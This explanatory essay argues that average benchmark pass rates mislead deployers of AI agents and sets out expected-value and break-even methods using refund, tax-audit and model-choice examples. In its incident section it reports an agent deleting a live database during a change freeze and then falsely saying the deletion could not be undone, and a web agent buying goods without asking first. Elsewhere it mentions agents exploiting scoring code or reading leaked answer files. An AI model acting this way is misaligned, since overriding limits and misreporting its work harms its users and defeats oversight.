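# Why average benchmark scores can mislead decisions to deploy AI agents

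## What a benchmark score records and what a deployer needs to know

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each next step and carries it out through tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's order database. Definitions vary slightly, and *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more complex its surroundings are, the less supervision it needs, and the more the model, rather than a fixed script, controls the order of steps. For deployers, the important property is that an agent acts directly. An agent that wrongly decides to give a refund sends the money itself, while a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it.

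Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, usually marked automatically. The headline result is normally the pass rate, the share of runs that the marking program counts as successful. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent instead needs to know how much better or worse off it will be for each task it hands over. An agent that loses the company money can have a higher pass rate than one that does not. However, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), deployers naturally assume that an agent with a good benchmark score is ready for real use.

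### How a benchmark marks a run

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the instruction to the final state. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial" and distinguishes the transcript, the record of everything that happened during the run, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. A flight-booking agent may finish by reporting that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A run tests the model together with the software that gives it instructions and executes its tool calls, so the score applies to that combination, not to the model alone.

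*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a much-used benchmark of this kind for customer service. A second language model plays the customer. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. The agent has a policy document and a set of database tools, but cannot see the customer's script. When the conversation ends, a program makes two checks. The database must be identical to the single correct end state, in which the bottle is marked for return, with the refund going to the right credit card, and nothing else has changed. The agent's messages must also contain the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. Each check yields 1 or 0, and the run's score is their product.

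The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Testers run each task one or more times, work out the share of successful runs for that task, and average the shares:

pass rate = average over all tasks of (successful runs ÷ total runs)

Every task therefore has the same weight, and every run counts as 1 or 0. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) reports results on τ²-Bench, the successor benchmark, where a partly correct run still scores zero and the overall score is a plain average of the retail, airline and telecom scores.

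The marking can be wrong in either direction. Yao and colleagues point out that a run can pass even though the agent issued the return without the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires. Anthropic describes the opposite case on τ²-Bench, where its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the expected one, but the run counted as a failure. Scores also overstate ability when an agent finds the answers in the test environment or exploits the scoring code, a problem that *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* examines. Better marking would fix these problems, but a deployer still couldn't tell from the score whether an agent gave up or refunded the wrong person, because both runs would correctly score zero.

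### The value of a run

The value of a run is what it gains, minus what it costs and the harm it does, compared with what would have happened without the agent. In this baseline, an employee or a fixed program might have handled the request. The value is negative if the run leaves the deployer worse off than the baseline would have.

Value is also random, in that nobody knows it before the run. Part of the uncertainty comes from which task arrives. A customer may want a change of address or a refund on a disputed order, and an agent that is nearly perfect at one may be poor at the other. The rest comes from the agent's behavior, because language models generate their output partly by chance, so the same request can succeed on one run and fail on another.

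Both kinds of variation appear in the τ-bench results. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, passed about 61% of retail runs. Yao and colleagues estimated the probability that it would pass all of eight attempts at the same task at about 25%. If the model had the same 61% chance of passing each task on every attempt, that probability would be about 2% (0.61 to the eighth power). If it always passed some tasks and always failed the others, the probability would be 61%. The actual result lies well inside that range, so the tasks differed in difficulty and the model was inconsistent on at least some of them.

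The expected value of a random quantity is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Over a very large number of similar runs, the total comes close to the expected value times the number of runs. The standard deviation measures how far single runs typically fall from that average. It is the square root of the average squared distance, so a few very distant outcomes can dominate it. The tail is the set of rare, extreme outcomes at one end of the distribution, which for a deployer usually means the largest losses.

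### Two refund agents

Suppose a shop must choose between two agents, A and B, to handle refund requests. Compared with an employee who makes no mistakes, either agent saves the shop $5 in labour on each request it handles correctly. A harmless failure, in which the agent doesn't resolve the request and the employee has to step in, costs $2. Only agent B issues wrong refunds, on two requests in a thousand, and each one costs $5,000.

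| Outcome | Value | Probability, agent A | Contribution, agent A | Probability, agent B | Contribution, agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | $5 | 90% | $4.50 | 95% | $4.75 |
| Harmless failure | −$2 | 10% | −$0.20 | 4.8% | −$0.10 |
| Wrong refund | −$5,000 | 0% | $0 | 0.2% | −$10.00 |
| **Expected value of a run** | | | **$4.30** | | **−$5.35** |

Agent B scores higher than agent A, 95% against 90%, but it loses the shop an average of $5.35 per run, while A earns $4.30. Over 10,000 requests, A earns about $43,000, and B can be expected to lose about $53,000. B looks better most of the time because 998 of every 1,000 runs end in a success or a cheap failure, and B succeeds more often than A. Its average loss comes entirely from the other two runs, which are expensive failures. They also raise the standard deviation of B's result per run to about $224, compared with about $2 for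 A.

The result depends on the baseline too. If the employee also issued a $5,000 refund by mistake on 0.2% of requests, the shop would already be losing an average of $10 per request, and each agent would be worth $10 more by comparison, raising B's value to $4.65 a run and A's to $14.30. A would still be worth more than B, but B, which the shop should have refused before, would now be better than the employee.

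### When the two averages agree

A pass rate and an expected value are both averages, and the resemblance helps to explain why people mix them up. They average different things. The pass rate gives each benchmark task equal weight and each run a 1 or a 0. The expected value weights each task by how often it will arrive in deployment, and gives each run its value in money or some other common unit:

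expected value = sum over tasks of (share of arrivals × average value of a run on that task)

A deployer can safely rank agents by pass rate alone if every success is worth the same amount, G, and every failure costs the same amount, C. With a pass rate of p, the expected value is p × G − (1 − p) × C, which equals p × (G + C) − C. This rises with p, so the agent with the higher pass rate is worth more. At the shop's prices for successes and harmless failures, each extra percentage point is worth 7 cents. If all of agent B's failures were harmless, its run would be worth $4.65, and the shop would be right to prefer it. B would stay ahead even with its wrong refunds if each cost less than about $177. The cost of failures can therefore vary, as long as the differences are too small or too rare to outweigh the gap in successes.

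This is nearly true of a coding agent that works on an isolated copy of a program, if automatic tests catch every bad change and the developer discards it. A failure then means losing the attempt and having to redo the work. Even in this case, a pass rate only ranks the agents. The best one is worth using only if its success rate exceeds a break-even rate determined by G, C and the baseline.

The tasks must also matter equally, or the benchmark must at least contain them in roughly the proportions the agent will see in use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that benchmark publishers report a measure of spread alongside the mean, such as the score at the 10th percentile of subject areas, and where possible a score reweighted to match a real deployment. Reweighting would help a shop whose customers mostly want address changes. It would not have helped with agent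 B, because a reweighted pass rate still counts a $5,000 refund the same as any other failure on that kind of task.

Running costs have to be similar too, and often they are not. *AI Agents That Matter* made this a central point in 2024, arguing that accuracy alone misleads people who are choosing agents. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Kapoor and colleagues found agents with much the same accuracy whose running costs differed by a factor of almost 100. They also found that calling a model again when its code failed the example tests, with a little more randomness each time, did about as well as the best of the elaborate designs. Their explanation was that researchers and buyers were using the same benchmarks. A researcher who wants to know whether a change in training improved a model has good reasons to leave out dollar prices, which fall over time and favour large companies,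 but a buyer does not. Their comparison counted only the cost of running the models, however, and agent B would lose money even if its runs were free.

Expected value corrects the pass rate on all these points, and it is often the right guide for a deployer who can absorb any single loss, but it may not settle the choice for one who can't. Imagine a third agent that earns $6 on every run except for one in a million, which causes a loss of $1 million. Its expected value is about $5 per run, better than agent A's. A shop with 1,000 requests a day would face roughly a 31% chance each year of at least one such loss. A small shop might not survive it, while a large retailer might accept the same odds without much worry.

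### Two costly runs from 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build programs by describing what they want. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent then falsely reported that the deletion could not be rolled back, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced an automatic separation between development databases and live ones.

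In the other, smaller case, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery in February 2025. Operator bought a dozen instead. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the bill as $31.43. According to Fowler's column, which the NZ Herald republished, the eggs cost $13.19 and the rest was fees and a tip. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and acknowledged that the safeguard had failed. In the same week, Operator had booked Fowler a restaurant table and found in the fine print of an internet plan that its low price was temporary.

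Both agents were capable, and a pass rate would have recorded each of these runs as one failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites both incidents in objecting that a mean success rate does not separate a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files. The incidents show that such severe failures can happen, but not how often, because nobody published the number of comparable runs that went well. A deployer therefore cannot compute an expected value from them.

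They do show that the size of a loss depends little on the agent's action alone. Lemkin got the data back, but in a 2026 case that Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, a coding agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, and the cloud provider's system erased the backups along with it. The two agents did much the same thing, and the losses differed because of what other people had set up beforehand.

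## Putting a value on each outcome, including harm

To compute an expected value, a deployer must assign a value to each possible outcome of a run. The shop in the refund example started with values of $5 for a success, −$2 for a harmless failure and −$5,000 for a wrong refund, but a real shop has to work them out. It must choose what counts as zero, list the kinds of outcome, price the ones it can, and decide what to do about harms that nobody can sensibly price. Evaluators of agents seldom do this, and Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) name evaluation by value as an open challenge in their survey of agent systems, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*.

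### Choosing the zero point

The value of a run here is how much better or worse the outcome is than it would have been without the agent. Researchers often use other baselines, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare the options in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They want to define when an AI system that pursues the wrong goal has caused a catastrophe, rather than only done less well than it could have, so they also have to decide which outcome counts as zero.

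A common reference point is the best possible result. An agent can fall well short of that and still leave everyone better off, so distance from the best result does not distinguish help from harm. The worst possible result is what a malicious and well-informed agent would achieve, and most accidents are mild by comparison. Some researchers use an agent that acts at random, but random actions do little damage in some settings and a great deal in others. An agent making random moves in the building game Minecraft would hardly change anything, while one sending random commands to a payment system might do a lot of damage.

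Marklund and colleagues set the value of deploying no agent, which they call the baseline value, to zero. Anything below it is harm. Even a robot that knocks over a vase ends up below the baseline, so they need a second reference point to show how far below is catastrophic. They use the "orthogonal value", the value of a world whose state has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it is the value of a sequence of states drawn from the simplest probability distribution that is independent of people's preferences. For Minecraft players who have spent years building a city, such a world would be something like a grid of random blocks, or of empty air. The players would have lost their city, but that is less bad for them than having it replaced with the city they most detest.

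If V₀ is the baseline value and V⊥ the orthogonal value, performance V is η-catastrophic, for some η between 0 and 1, when

V ≤ V₀ − η × (V₀ − V⊥)

In Marklund and colleagues' small grid world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent would be 0.5-catastrophic if its performance were 3.9 or lower.

Performance in this definition is itself an expected value, so an agent that has a 1% chance of reducing the world to its orthogonal value and otherwise matches the baseline is only 0.01-catastrophic. A deployer who worries about the 1% has to look at that outcome separately, but can still use the definition's two reference points. A shop might set the employee's work at zero and the loss of all its customer records at the far end of the scale, then decide where a $5,000 refund falls between them.

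### Pricing the outcomes that have a price

A list of outcomes should separate those that differ a lot in value, but it does not need to include every way an agent can go wrong. For a refund agent, the list might include a correct refund, a request left for an employee, a refund that is too large, a refund to the wrong person, and the disclosure of a customer's data. Some runs that pass a benchmark may need their own entry, such as a correct return processed without the confirmation the shop's policy requires.

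Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, give a formula for turning such a list into a number. RADE stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency. They first add up the expected costs of a request:

cost = model use + retries + human review + sum over priced failures of (probability × damage)

They then subtract this from U, the expected value of the requests that end in a correct result:

RADE = U − λ × cost

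The factor λ converts money into the units of U, and is 1 if U is already in money. A request still counts towards U if a human reviewer had to finish it, because the cost already includes the reviewer's time. The damage term covers only the harm a failure causes. U is already lower because the request didn't succeed, so including that loss in the damage term would count it twice.

If the shop treats the $2 for each harmless failure as a review cost and each wrong refund as damage, the formula gives agents A and B the same values as before, because the shop already measured everything relative to its employee. Since the formula contains no baseline, a deployer who uses absolute amounts has to calculate the employee's value with the same formula and subtract it.

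Abbas and colleagues show why dividing value by cost, rather than subtracting cost from value, can mislead. Suppose one system completes 20% of requests correctly at 1 cent per request, another completes 90% at 10 cents, and each correct completion is worth $1. The cheaper system has the higher ratio of value to cost, at 20 compared with 9. But its value minus cost is 19 cents per request, compared with 80 cents for the other system, so on 1,000 requests the operator would gain $190 from the cheaper system and $800 from the more expensive one.

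A ratio also depends on what counts as zero value. If the old method already delivered 19 cents of value per request, only the value above that would count, and the two ratios would become 1 and 7.1, reversing the order. The differences would fall to 0 and 61 cents, leaving their order and the gap between them unchanged. The ratio is the better guide only when the budget is fixed and there are more requests than it can cover. With $10 to spend, the cheap system could attempt 1,000 requests and complete 200, while the expensive one could attempt 100 and complete 90. Most deployers have a set number of requests to handle, so the difference is the better guide for them.

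### Harms without a defensible price

People can rank some harms by severity without being able to put a dollar figure on them. Abbas and colleagues give the examples of a severe clinical error and the disclosure of sensitive personal data. They leave these out of the sum, since adding a severity score to an amount of money produces a number with no meaningful unit. (The same would apply to severity ratings from AI judges.) Each such harm gets a fixed limit instead:

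probability of harm k per request ≤ limit for harm k

RADE excludes any system that exceeds a limit, however valuable it is otherwise, and ranks only the rest. Deployers can also set limits on failures they have assigned a value, and on delay, exposure of private data and use of computing resources. A limit often changes what an agent is allowed to do rather than which agent to buy. For instance, Abbas and colleagues suggest that a support assistant might draft the explanation of a refund but need a separate check before issuing the money.

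Setting a limit avoids false precision, but it still requires judgement. Under a limit of 0.01%, an agent that discloses data on 0.009% of runs ranks equal to one that never does. The limit also implies a dollar value for preventing a disclosure. If the shop turns down an agent worth $1 more per run because it discloses data on 0.02% of runs instead of 0.01%, it is acting as if preventing one disclosure is worth at least $10,000 ($1 ÷ 0.0001). If the shop finds that figure absurd, it has probably set the wrong limit. It should also multiply the limit by the number of requests it handles. At 1,000 requests a day, a limit of 0.01% allows an average of one disclosure every ten days.

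### Negative marks for wrong answers

Much of the benefit of valuing outcomes can come from giving a separate value to just one more of them. On a test of factual questions, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline to answer. Ordinary marking gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing when unsure never lowers a model's score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

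They propose taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence level stated in the instructions. Declining still scores 0. If a model has a probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if the model's confidence, c, is greater than the threshold, t, so the best strategy is to answer only in that case. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, and 90% needs a penalty of 9. For 75%, Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. When t is 0, there is no penalty, as in ordinary marking, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making.

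A deployer can use the same calculation to decide when an agent should act and when it should hand over. Suppose every wrong action by the shop's agent is a mistaken $5,000 refund. Handing the request to the employee costs $2, so acting correctly is worth $7 more than handing over, and acting wrongly is worth $4,998 less. The agent should act only if it is more than 99.86% sure (4,998 ÷ 5,005). This threshold is useful only if the agent's confidence is accurate. A benchmark's penalty for errors can be very different from a deployer's. For example, an agent trained to answer whenever it was more than 50% sure would be dangerous with refunds.

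*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) applies a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer on 6,000 factual questions covering 42 topics. The signed score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and ranges from −100 to 100. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 tied on accuracy, at 39%. Of the questions they failed to answer correctly, Grok 4 answered 64% wrongly and GPT-5 81%, and they mostly declined the rest. Grok 4 therefore got 39% of all questions wrong and GPT-5 49%, for signed scores of about 0 and −10. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing firm that runs it, ranked Grok 4 first on accuracy but an Anthropic model first on the signed score, because the Anthropic model gave fewer wrong answers.

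The two rankings sometimes agree, as they did for the top three entries in the summer 2026 results from Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5 led with 65% accuracy and a signed score of 43, which implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. Claude Opus 5 was second with 61% and 37, so about 24% of its answers were wrong. Because Fable 5 had more right answers and fewer wrong ones, it would stay ahead of Opus 5 under any penalty for wrong answers.

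In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from before and after that change are not comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 on accuracy in the new version, but at its highest effort setting it gives a wrong answer on 59% of the questions it does not get right. A signed score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, penalizes this heavily. A hypothetical model with 60% accuracy and the same rate of wrong answers would score about 36, while one with 50% accuracy that answered only 10% of the rest wrongly would score 45.

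### An audit benchmark priced in fines

Tax auditing is a good subject for more detailed pricing because the law sets many of the prices. *Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) presents malha, a benchmark that scores an agent in reais (R$) for auditing a Brazilian company's books. Other benchmarks of professional work, such as OpenAI's GDPval, award points. Both authors work for Avenza Cloud. They disclose that Caio Theodoro works on a commercial AI gateway and say that malha uses nothing from it.

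A program generates a full fiscal year for an invented company, with invoices, a journal, monthly trial balances and two digital filings that Brazilian companies send to the tax authority. It then plants defects from a list of 15 kinds and recalculates the documents that depend on them, so the books usually remain consistent. Fixed rules can in principle find 11 of the kinds, such as duplicated entries and forged totals. The other four require judgement, such as a private expense booked as a business cost. The agent has at most 60 tool calls to search the records, read documents, run a rules checker and flag findings. A finding counts only if it names the right kind of defect and cites the right record.

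The score is a loss, so lower is better:

loss = sum over missed defects of the expected penalty + R$250 × number of false alarms

The R$250 stands for the professional time that somebody spends on a false alarm. For a defect in how a filing is presented, the penalty is 0.5% of the company's annual revenue. For one in a particular transaction, it is 5% of the amount, up to 1% of revenue. For a defect that requires judgement, it is

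audit probability × 1.75 × amount

which is the amount itself plus a 75% fine, if the tax authority audits. Theodoro and Theodoro's abstract describes every missed defect as costing its fine times the audit probability, but the formula applies the probability only to the judgement defects and to part of the penalty for a few others. If the agent misses R$40,000 of private spending and the audit probability is 15%, the expected penalty is R$10,500, as much as 42 false alarms.

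In the first experiment, two agents each audited 30 companies three times. At an audit probability of 15%, the agent labelled gemini-hydrogen lost an average of R$12,331 and deepseek-v4-pro lost R$13,955. Both lost far less than submitting no findings (R$24,360) but more than the rules engine alone (R$9,140). Theodoro and Theodoro then re-scored the same runs from their logs at three audit probabilities. The re-scoring changed the agents' losses slightly, so the 15% row below does not exactly match those averages. A positive number means the agent lost more than the rules engine, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

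| Audit probability | gemini-hydrogen minus rules engine | deepseek-v4-pro minus rules engine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +R$5,087 (1,107 to 9,729) | +R$5,417 (2,442 to 8,928) |
| 15% | +R$2,682 (−2,044 to 7,902) | +R$4,439 (1,219 to 8,133) |
| 40% | −R$3,329 (−10,910 to 4,231) | +R$1,993 (−2,981 to 6,965) |

The agents did the same things in all three rows. The rules engine caught the rule-based defect in 28 of the 30 companies and none of the judgement defects, while gemini-hydrogen caught about 58% of each type. A higher audit probability makes judgement defects more expensive to miss, which increases the rules engine's loss most. The loss rises linearly with the audit probability, so the table can be used to calculate where the ranking changes. Gemini-hydrogen matches the rules engine at an audit probability of about 26%, and deepseek-v4-pro would match it at about 60%. Even at 40%, gemini-hydrogen's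 interval includes zero, so its lead could be due to chance.

Theodoro and Theodoro call these results exploratory because the agents could open a file that listed the kinds of defect in each company, and in most of the runs they checked, the agents had read it. This leak may have affected the results a lot. When they later ran a different model on the original set-up, it lost an average of R$23,987 with the file available and R$35,155 without it.

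#### The hybrid that won on average

A later version adds scanned documents and four kinds of defect that are visible only in the scans. On 60 newly generated companies with poor-quality scans, Theodoro and Theodoro compared a strong set of rules with a hybrid, in which an agent looks for anything the rules missed. The hybrid's average loss was R$679 lower, with an interval from R$95 higher to R$1,609 lower. But its loss was lower for only nine companies, higher for 45 and equal for six. Across all 60 companies, the hybrid found nine more real defects and raised 123 more false alarms.

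A firm that audits thousands of companies pays the total bill, and a few valuable catches can justify many small costs, so their claim that "the mean is the wrong summary of what happened" is too strong. Counting companies, like counting passes, ignores the amounts. The better reasons to doubt the average are that it rests on nine catches and depends on the price of a false alarm. Those catches were worth about R$71,500 in total, or R$581 for each of the 123 false alarms, and if a false alarm costs more than that, the hybrid does worse than the rules on average. At R$1,500, the other price they tested, it costs R$1,883 more per company than the rules. The number of false alarms may also be specific to this test, since the agent was told that a rejected finding cost nothing.

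A simpler system, in which the same model only transcribed each scanned page and the rules did the auditing, had a lower loss than the hybrid for 54 companies and a higher loss for none.

These results are exploratory too, because the checking program could confirm only 121 of the 123 planted defects, and the plan that Theodoro and Theodoro had registered in advance ruled out any confirmed finding in that case. They also retract claims from earlier drafts that an agent looking at the scanned images beat simple text-recognition rules on poor scans and beat the same model working from extracted text. Both advantages disappeared on the new companies. In the older set, companies with more scan defects also had more scans, so the number of scans could have given the defects away, but they cannot tell whether this or chance explains the earlier results.

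A further test used 30 companies where the evidence for four kinds of defect had been reworded so that it no longer matched the rules' keywords. A text-only agent lost R$7,514 less per company than the rules, but the whole advantage came from delivery stamps with the date in a format that the rules could not read. Without those defects, the agent lost R$927 more than the rules, with an interval that includes zero.

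Malha also has no human baseline. A perfect audit scores zero, and the systems are compared with rules engines. An accounting firm that would otherwise use an accountant cannot tell from these figures whether any of the systems would be worth using.

### The objection that prices are guesses

Nobody measured the R$250 cost of a false alarm, and Theodoro and Theodoro describe the audit probability as a judgement. A company selling the hybrid could publish the result at R$250, while a company selling the rules could publish it at R$1,500, and both calculations would be correct. A sceptic might reasonably prefer a pass rate because it includes no price that someone could adjust after seeing the results.

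But anyone who chooses an agent by its pass rate is also putting a price on each error, and the price is the same for all of them. Few people would choose equal prices if they had to write them down. A shop that picks agent B for its 95% pass rate is treating a $5,000 refund and a $2 handover as the same loss. In malha, counting every error equally would rule out the hybrid, because it made nine fewer misses but 123 more false alarms. Counting this way gives a missed defect the same weight as a false alarm, although at R$250 the average catch was worth about 32 false alarms.

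A deployer can't avoid judging what each outcome is worth by leaving the values out. But this doesn't apply to a researcher who uses a pass rate to measure ability rather than to choose a product. Unequal values also aren't always better than equal ones. If wrong refunds really cost $50 and the shop guessed $5,000, it would wrongly reject agent B, whereas the pass rate would have led it to the right choice.

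Setting values in advance makes it harder to choose them to get a desired result. Theodoro and Theodoro registered their two values for a false alarm and three audit probabilities before they generated the 60 companies. Values set in advance can still be wrong, so it also helps to report results over a range of them. Abbas and colleagues recommend this for λ when people disagree about the exchange rate. Kalai and colleagues accept that their thresholds may be somewhat arbitrary, and ask only that the instructions state them.

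Testing a range of prices for a harm often shows that a rough estimate is enough. With the other figures unchanged, agent B is the best choice if a wrong refund costs less than about $177. Between $177 and about $2,327, A is better than B, but B is still better than the employee working without an agent. Above $2,327, B is worse than having no agent. A shop that is unsure whether a wrong refund costs it $3,000 or $8,000 can therefore reject B without a more precise estimate.

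In other cases the answer depends on the price of a false alarm. Across the six combinations of audit probability and false-alarm price in the hybrid study, the hybrid was clearly better in one, the rules were clearly better in two, and three were inconclusive. An accounting firm can time how long its staff take to dismiss a false alarm and check whether that time costs more or less than R$581. It can use its own figure because Theodoro and Theodoro published the number of catches and false alarms along with the average loss. With only a pass rate, or only a total in reais, the firm could not apply its own price.

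## When expected value favours deployment

After putting a value on each outcome, a deployer can compare the expected value of an agent's run with the baseline's. The agent is worth using if its expected value is at least as high, provided that the deployer can absorb any single loss. The break-even success rate is the lowest success rate at which the agent's expected value matches the baseline's.

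### The break-even success rate

Suppose a success gains G, a failure loses L, every run costs c whether or not it succeeds, and the baseline is worth b per task. If the agent succeeds with probability p, a run is worth

p × G − (1 − p) × L − c

This is at least b when

p ≥ (L + c + b) ÷ (G + L)

The refund shop measured G and L against an employee who makes no mistakes, so its b is 0. If a deployer measures them in absolute amounts instead, b is the value of the employee's work.

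With the shop's gain of $5 per success, and b at 0, the break-even rate depends heavily on what a failure costs:

| Loss from a failure | Break-even rate, no running cost | Successes needed to pay for one failure | Break-even rate, running cost of $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 29% | 0.4 | 43% |
| $50 | 91% | 10 | 93% |
| $500 | 99.0% | 100 | 99.2% |
| $5,000 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 99.92% |

An agent that succeeds 95% of the time, earns $5 per success and costs nothing to run makes an average of $2.25 a run if each failure costs $50. If each failure costs $500, it loses an average of $20.25 a run.

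Some current agents would meet only the lowest of these thresholds. In *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of work on professional spreadsheets, the best of 20 model configurations, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts. With no running costs and a baseline of zero, an agent with that success rate is worth using only if a failure costs less than about 62% of what a success gains, or $3.10 for the shop.

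Running costs matter most when failures are cheap. An extra dollar per run raises the break-even rate by 14 percentage points if a failure costs $2, but by only 0.2 points if it costs $500. If c and b together exceed G, no success rate is high enough. Deployers can't assume that c will fall. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price of AI models of a given quality was falling by about half each year, but that the price per completed task had stopped falling. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, increased the amount of text used per task faster than the price of text fell.

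### Several kinds of failure, and two agents

Most agents can fail in more than one way, so L in the break-even formula should be the average cost of a failure. Agent A's failures are all harmless and cost $2 on average, which gives a break-even success rate of 29%. Agent B's failures cost about $202 on average, because one in 25 of them is a $5,000 refund. Its break-even rate is 97.6%, so its actual rate of 95% is too low.

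The 97.6% break-even rate holds only if B's wrong refunds and harmless failures become rarer in the same proportion. If B's developer eliminates every harmless failure and leaves wrong refunds at 0.2% of requests, B succeeds 99.8% of the time but still loses about $5 a run, only 34 cents less than before. Each remaining failure costs $5,000, so the break-even rate rises to 99.9%. If the developer instead leaves the harmless failures alone and cuts wrong refunds to a little over 0.09%, B breaks even at a pass rate of about 95.1%.

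To choose between two agents, a deployer compares their expected values directly. If their failures cost the same, the comparison is simple. Each failure that the better agent avoids is worth G + L, since the deployer gets the gain and escapes the loss. The agent with the higher success rate is worth its higher running cost when

difference in success rate × (G + L) > difference in running cost

At the shop, an agent that costs 50 cents more per run must succeed about 7 percentage points more often if failures cost $2, but only 0.1 points more often if they cost $500.

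### Prices for mistakes and delay

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, apply this reasoning to the choice of a language model. Researchers usually plot models on a chart of accuracy against cost, which rules out any model that another beats on both but cannot choose between a cheap, error-prone model and an accurate, expensive one. Zellinger and Thomson instead add up what each question costs the deployer:

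cost = running cost + price of delay × time taken + price of error (if wrong) + price of abstention (if the model declines)

Each price is the most that the deployer would pay to avoid one error, one second of delay or one refusal to answer (an abstention). A correct answer counts as zero, so the price of an error includes the missed gain and corresponds to G + L. The deployer can also use the formula to decide whether to use a model at all. If the alternative is to send every question to a person, each question costs the price of an abstention, so a model is worth using only if its average cost per question is lower.

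In one experiment, three reasoning models and three ordinary ones answered 500 of the hardest questions from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The reasoning models made far fewer errors, but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their ranking is out of date. The more lasting result is how low the cost of an error had to be for the cheaper models to be the better choice.

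If delay costs nothing, that threshold is $0.01 per mistake in the abstract and conclusion, but $0.20 in the detailed results. Even the higher figure is tiny. A mistake that takes a person just five minutes to redo costs more than $0.20 at any wage above $2.40 an hour. Delay can raise the threshold a lot. When waiting was priced at $5 a minute, reasoning models were generally the better choice only if a mistake cost more than $10.

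The second comparison was between a large model alone and a cascade, in which a small model answers first and passes the question to the large model if it is unsure. Again ignoring delay, the large model alone was generally better once a mistake cost more than $0.10. But a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B beat the large model in most of the scenarios tested, including some with mistakes priced at $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B performed poorly by itself, but it was good at recognizing when its own answers were wrong. Zellinger and Thomson note that they also used it to mark the answers, which may have biased the results in its favour.

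They conclude that deployers who automate meaningful work should usually buy the most powerful model. A deployer can check this for current models by dividing the extra running cost by the reduction in the error rate. If a stronger model costs $1 more per task and lowers the error rate by 5 percentage points, it is worth buying when an error costs more than $20. But this method assumes that all errors cost the same, so it would favour a stronger model that made fewer but much worse mistakes, which was the shop's problem with agent B.

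The price put on an error can also be too low. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson multiply an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, roughly 1 in 1,500, and get $333 per error. This covers the doctor's payouts but not the harm to patients who never sue, who on these figures are nearly all of the patients affected.

### Errors that get past review

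Human review can make an agent worth deploying, because it turns some severe failures into harmless ones. Suppose an employee reviews each of agent B's actions before it takes effect, at a cost of $1 per request, and catches 90% of the wrong refunds. Wrong refunds would then cost an average of $1 per request instead of $10, and B's expected value would rise from −$5.35 to about $2.65. B would be better than the employee working alone as long as a review cost less than about $3.65. Even if reviews were free, B would be worth less than agent A, which has an expected value of $4.30 without review.

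A real reviewer does not have a fixed catch rate, because someone who hurries saves time and misses more. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, therefore argues that anyone claiming that AI saves time should report two numbers together. One is the time saved per task, counting everything up to the moment the worker hands over the result. The other is the change in escaped defects, the errors that pass review and reach whoever uses the work. Auditors count these in the finished work of both groups, with and without AI, and are not told which is which. Dividing one number by the other gives the break-even defect cost:

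break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped defects per task

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if an escaped defect takes less than 600 minutes (18 ÷ 0.03), or ten hours, to deal with. A tool that adds 6 minutes per task but prevents two defects per hundred is worth using only if a defect takes more than 300 minutes (6 ÷ 0.02) to deal with.

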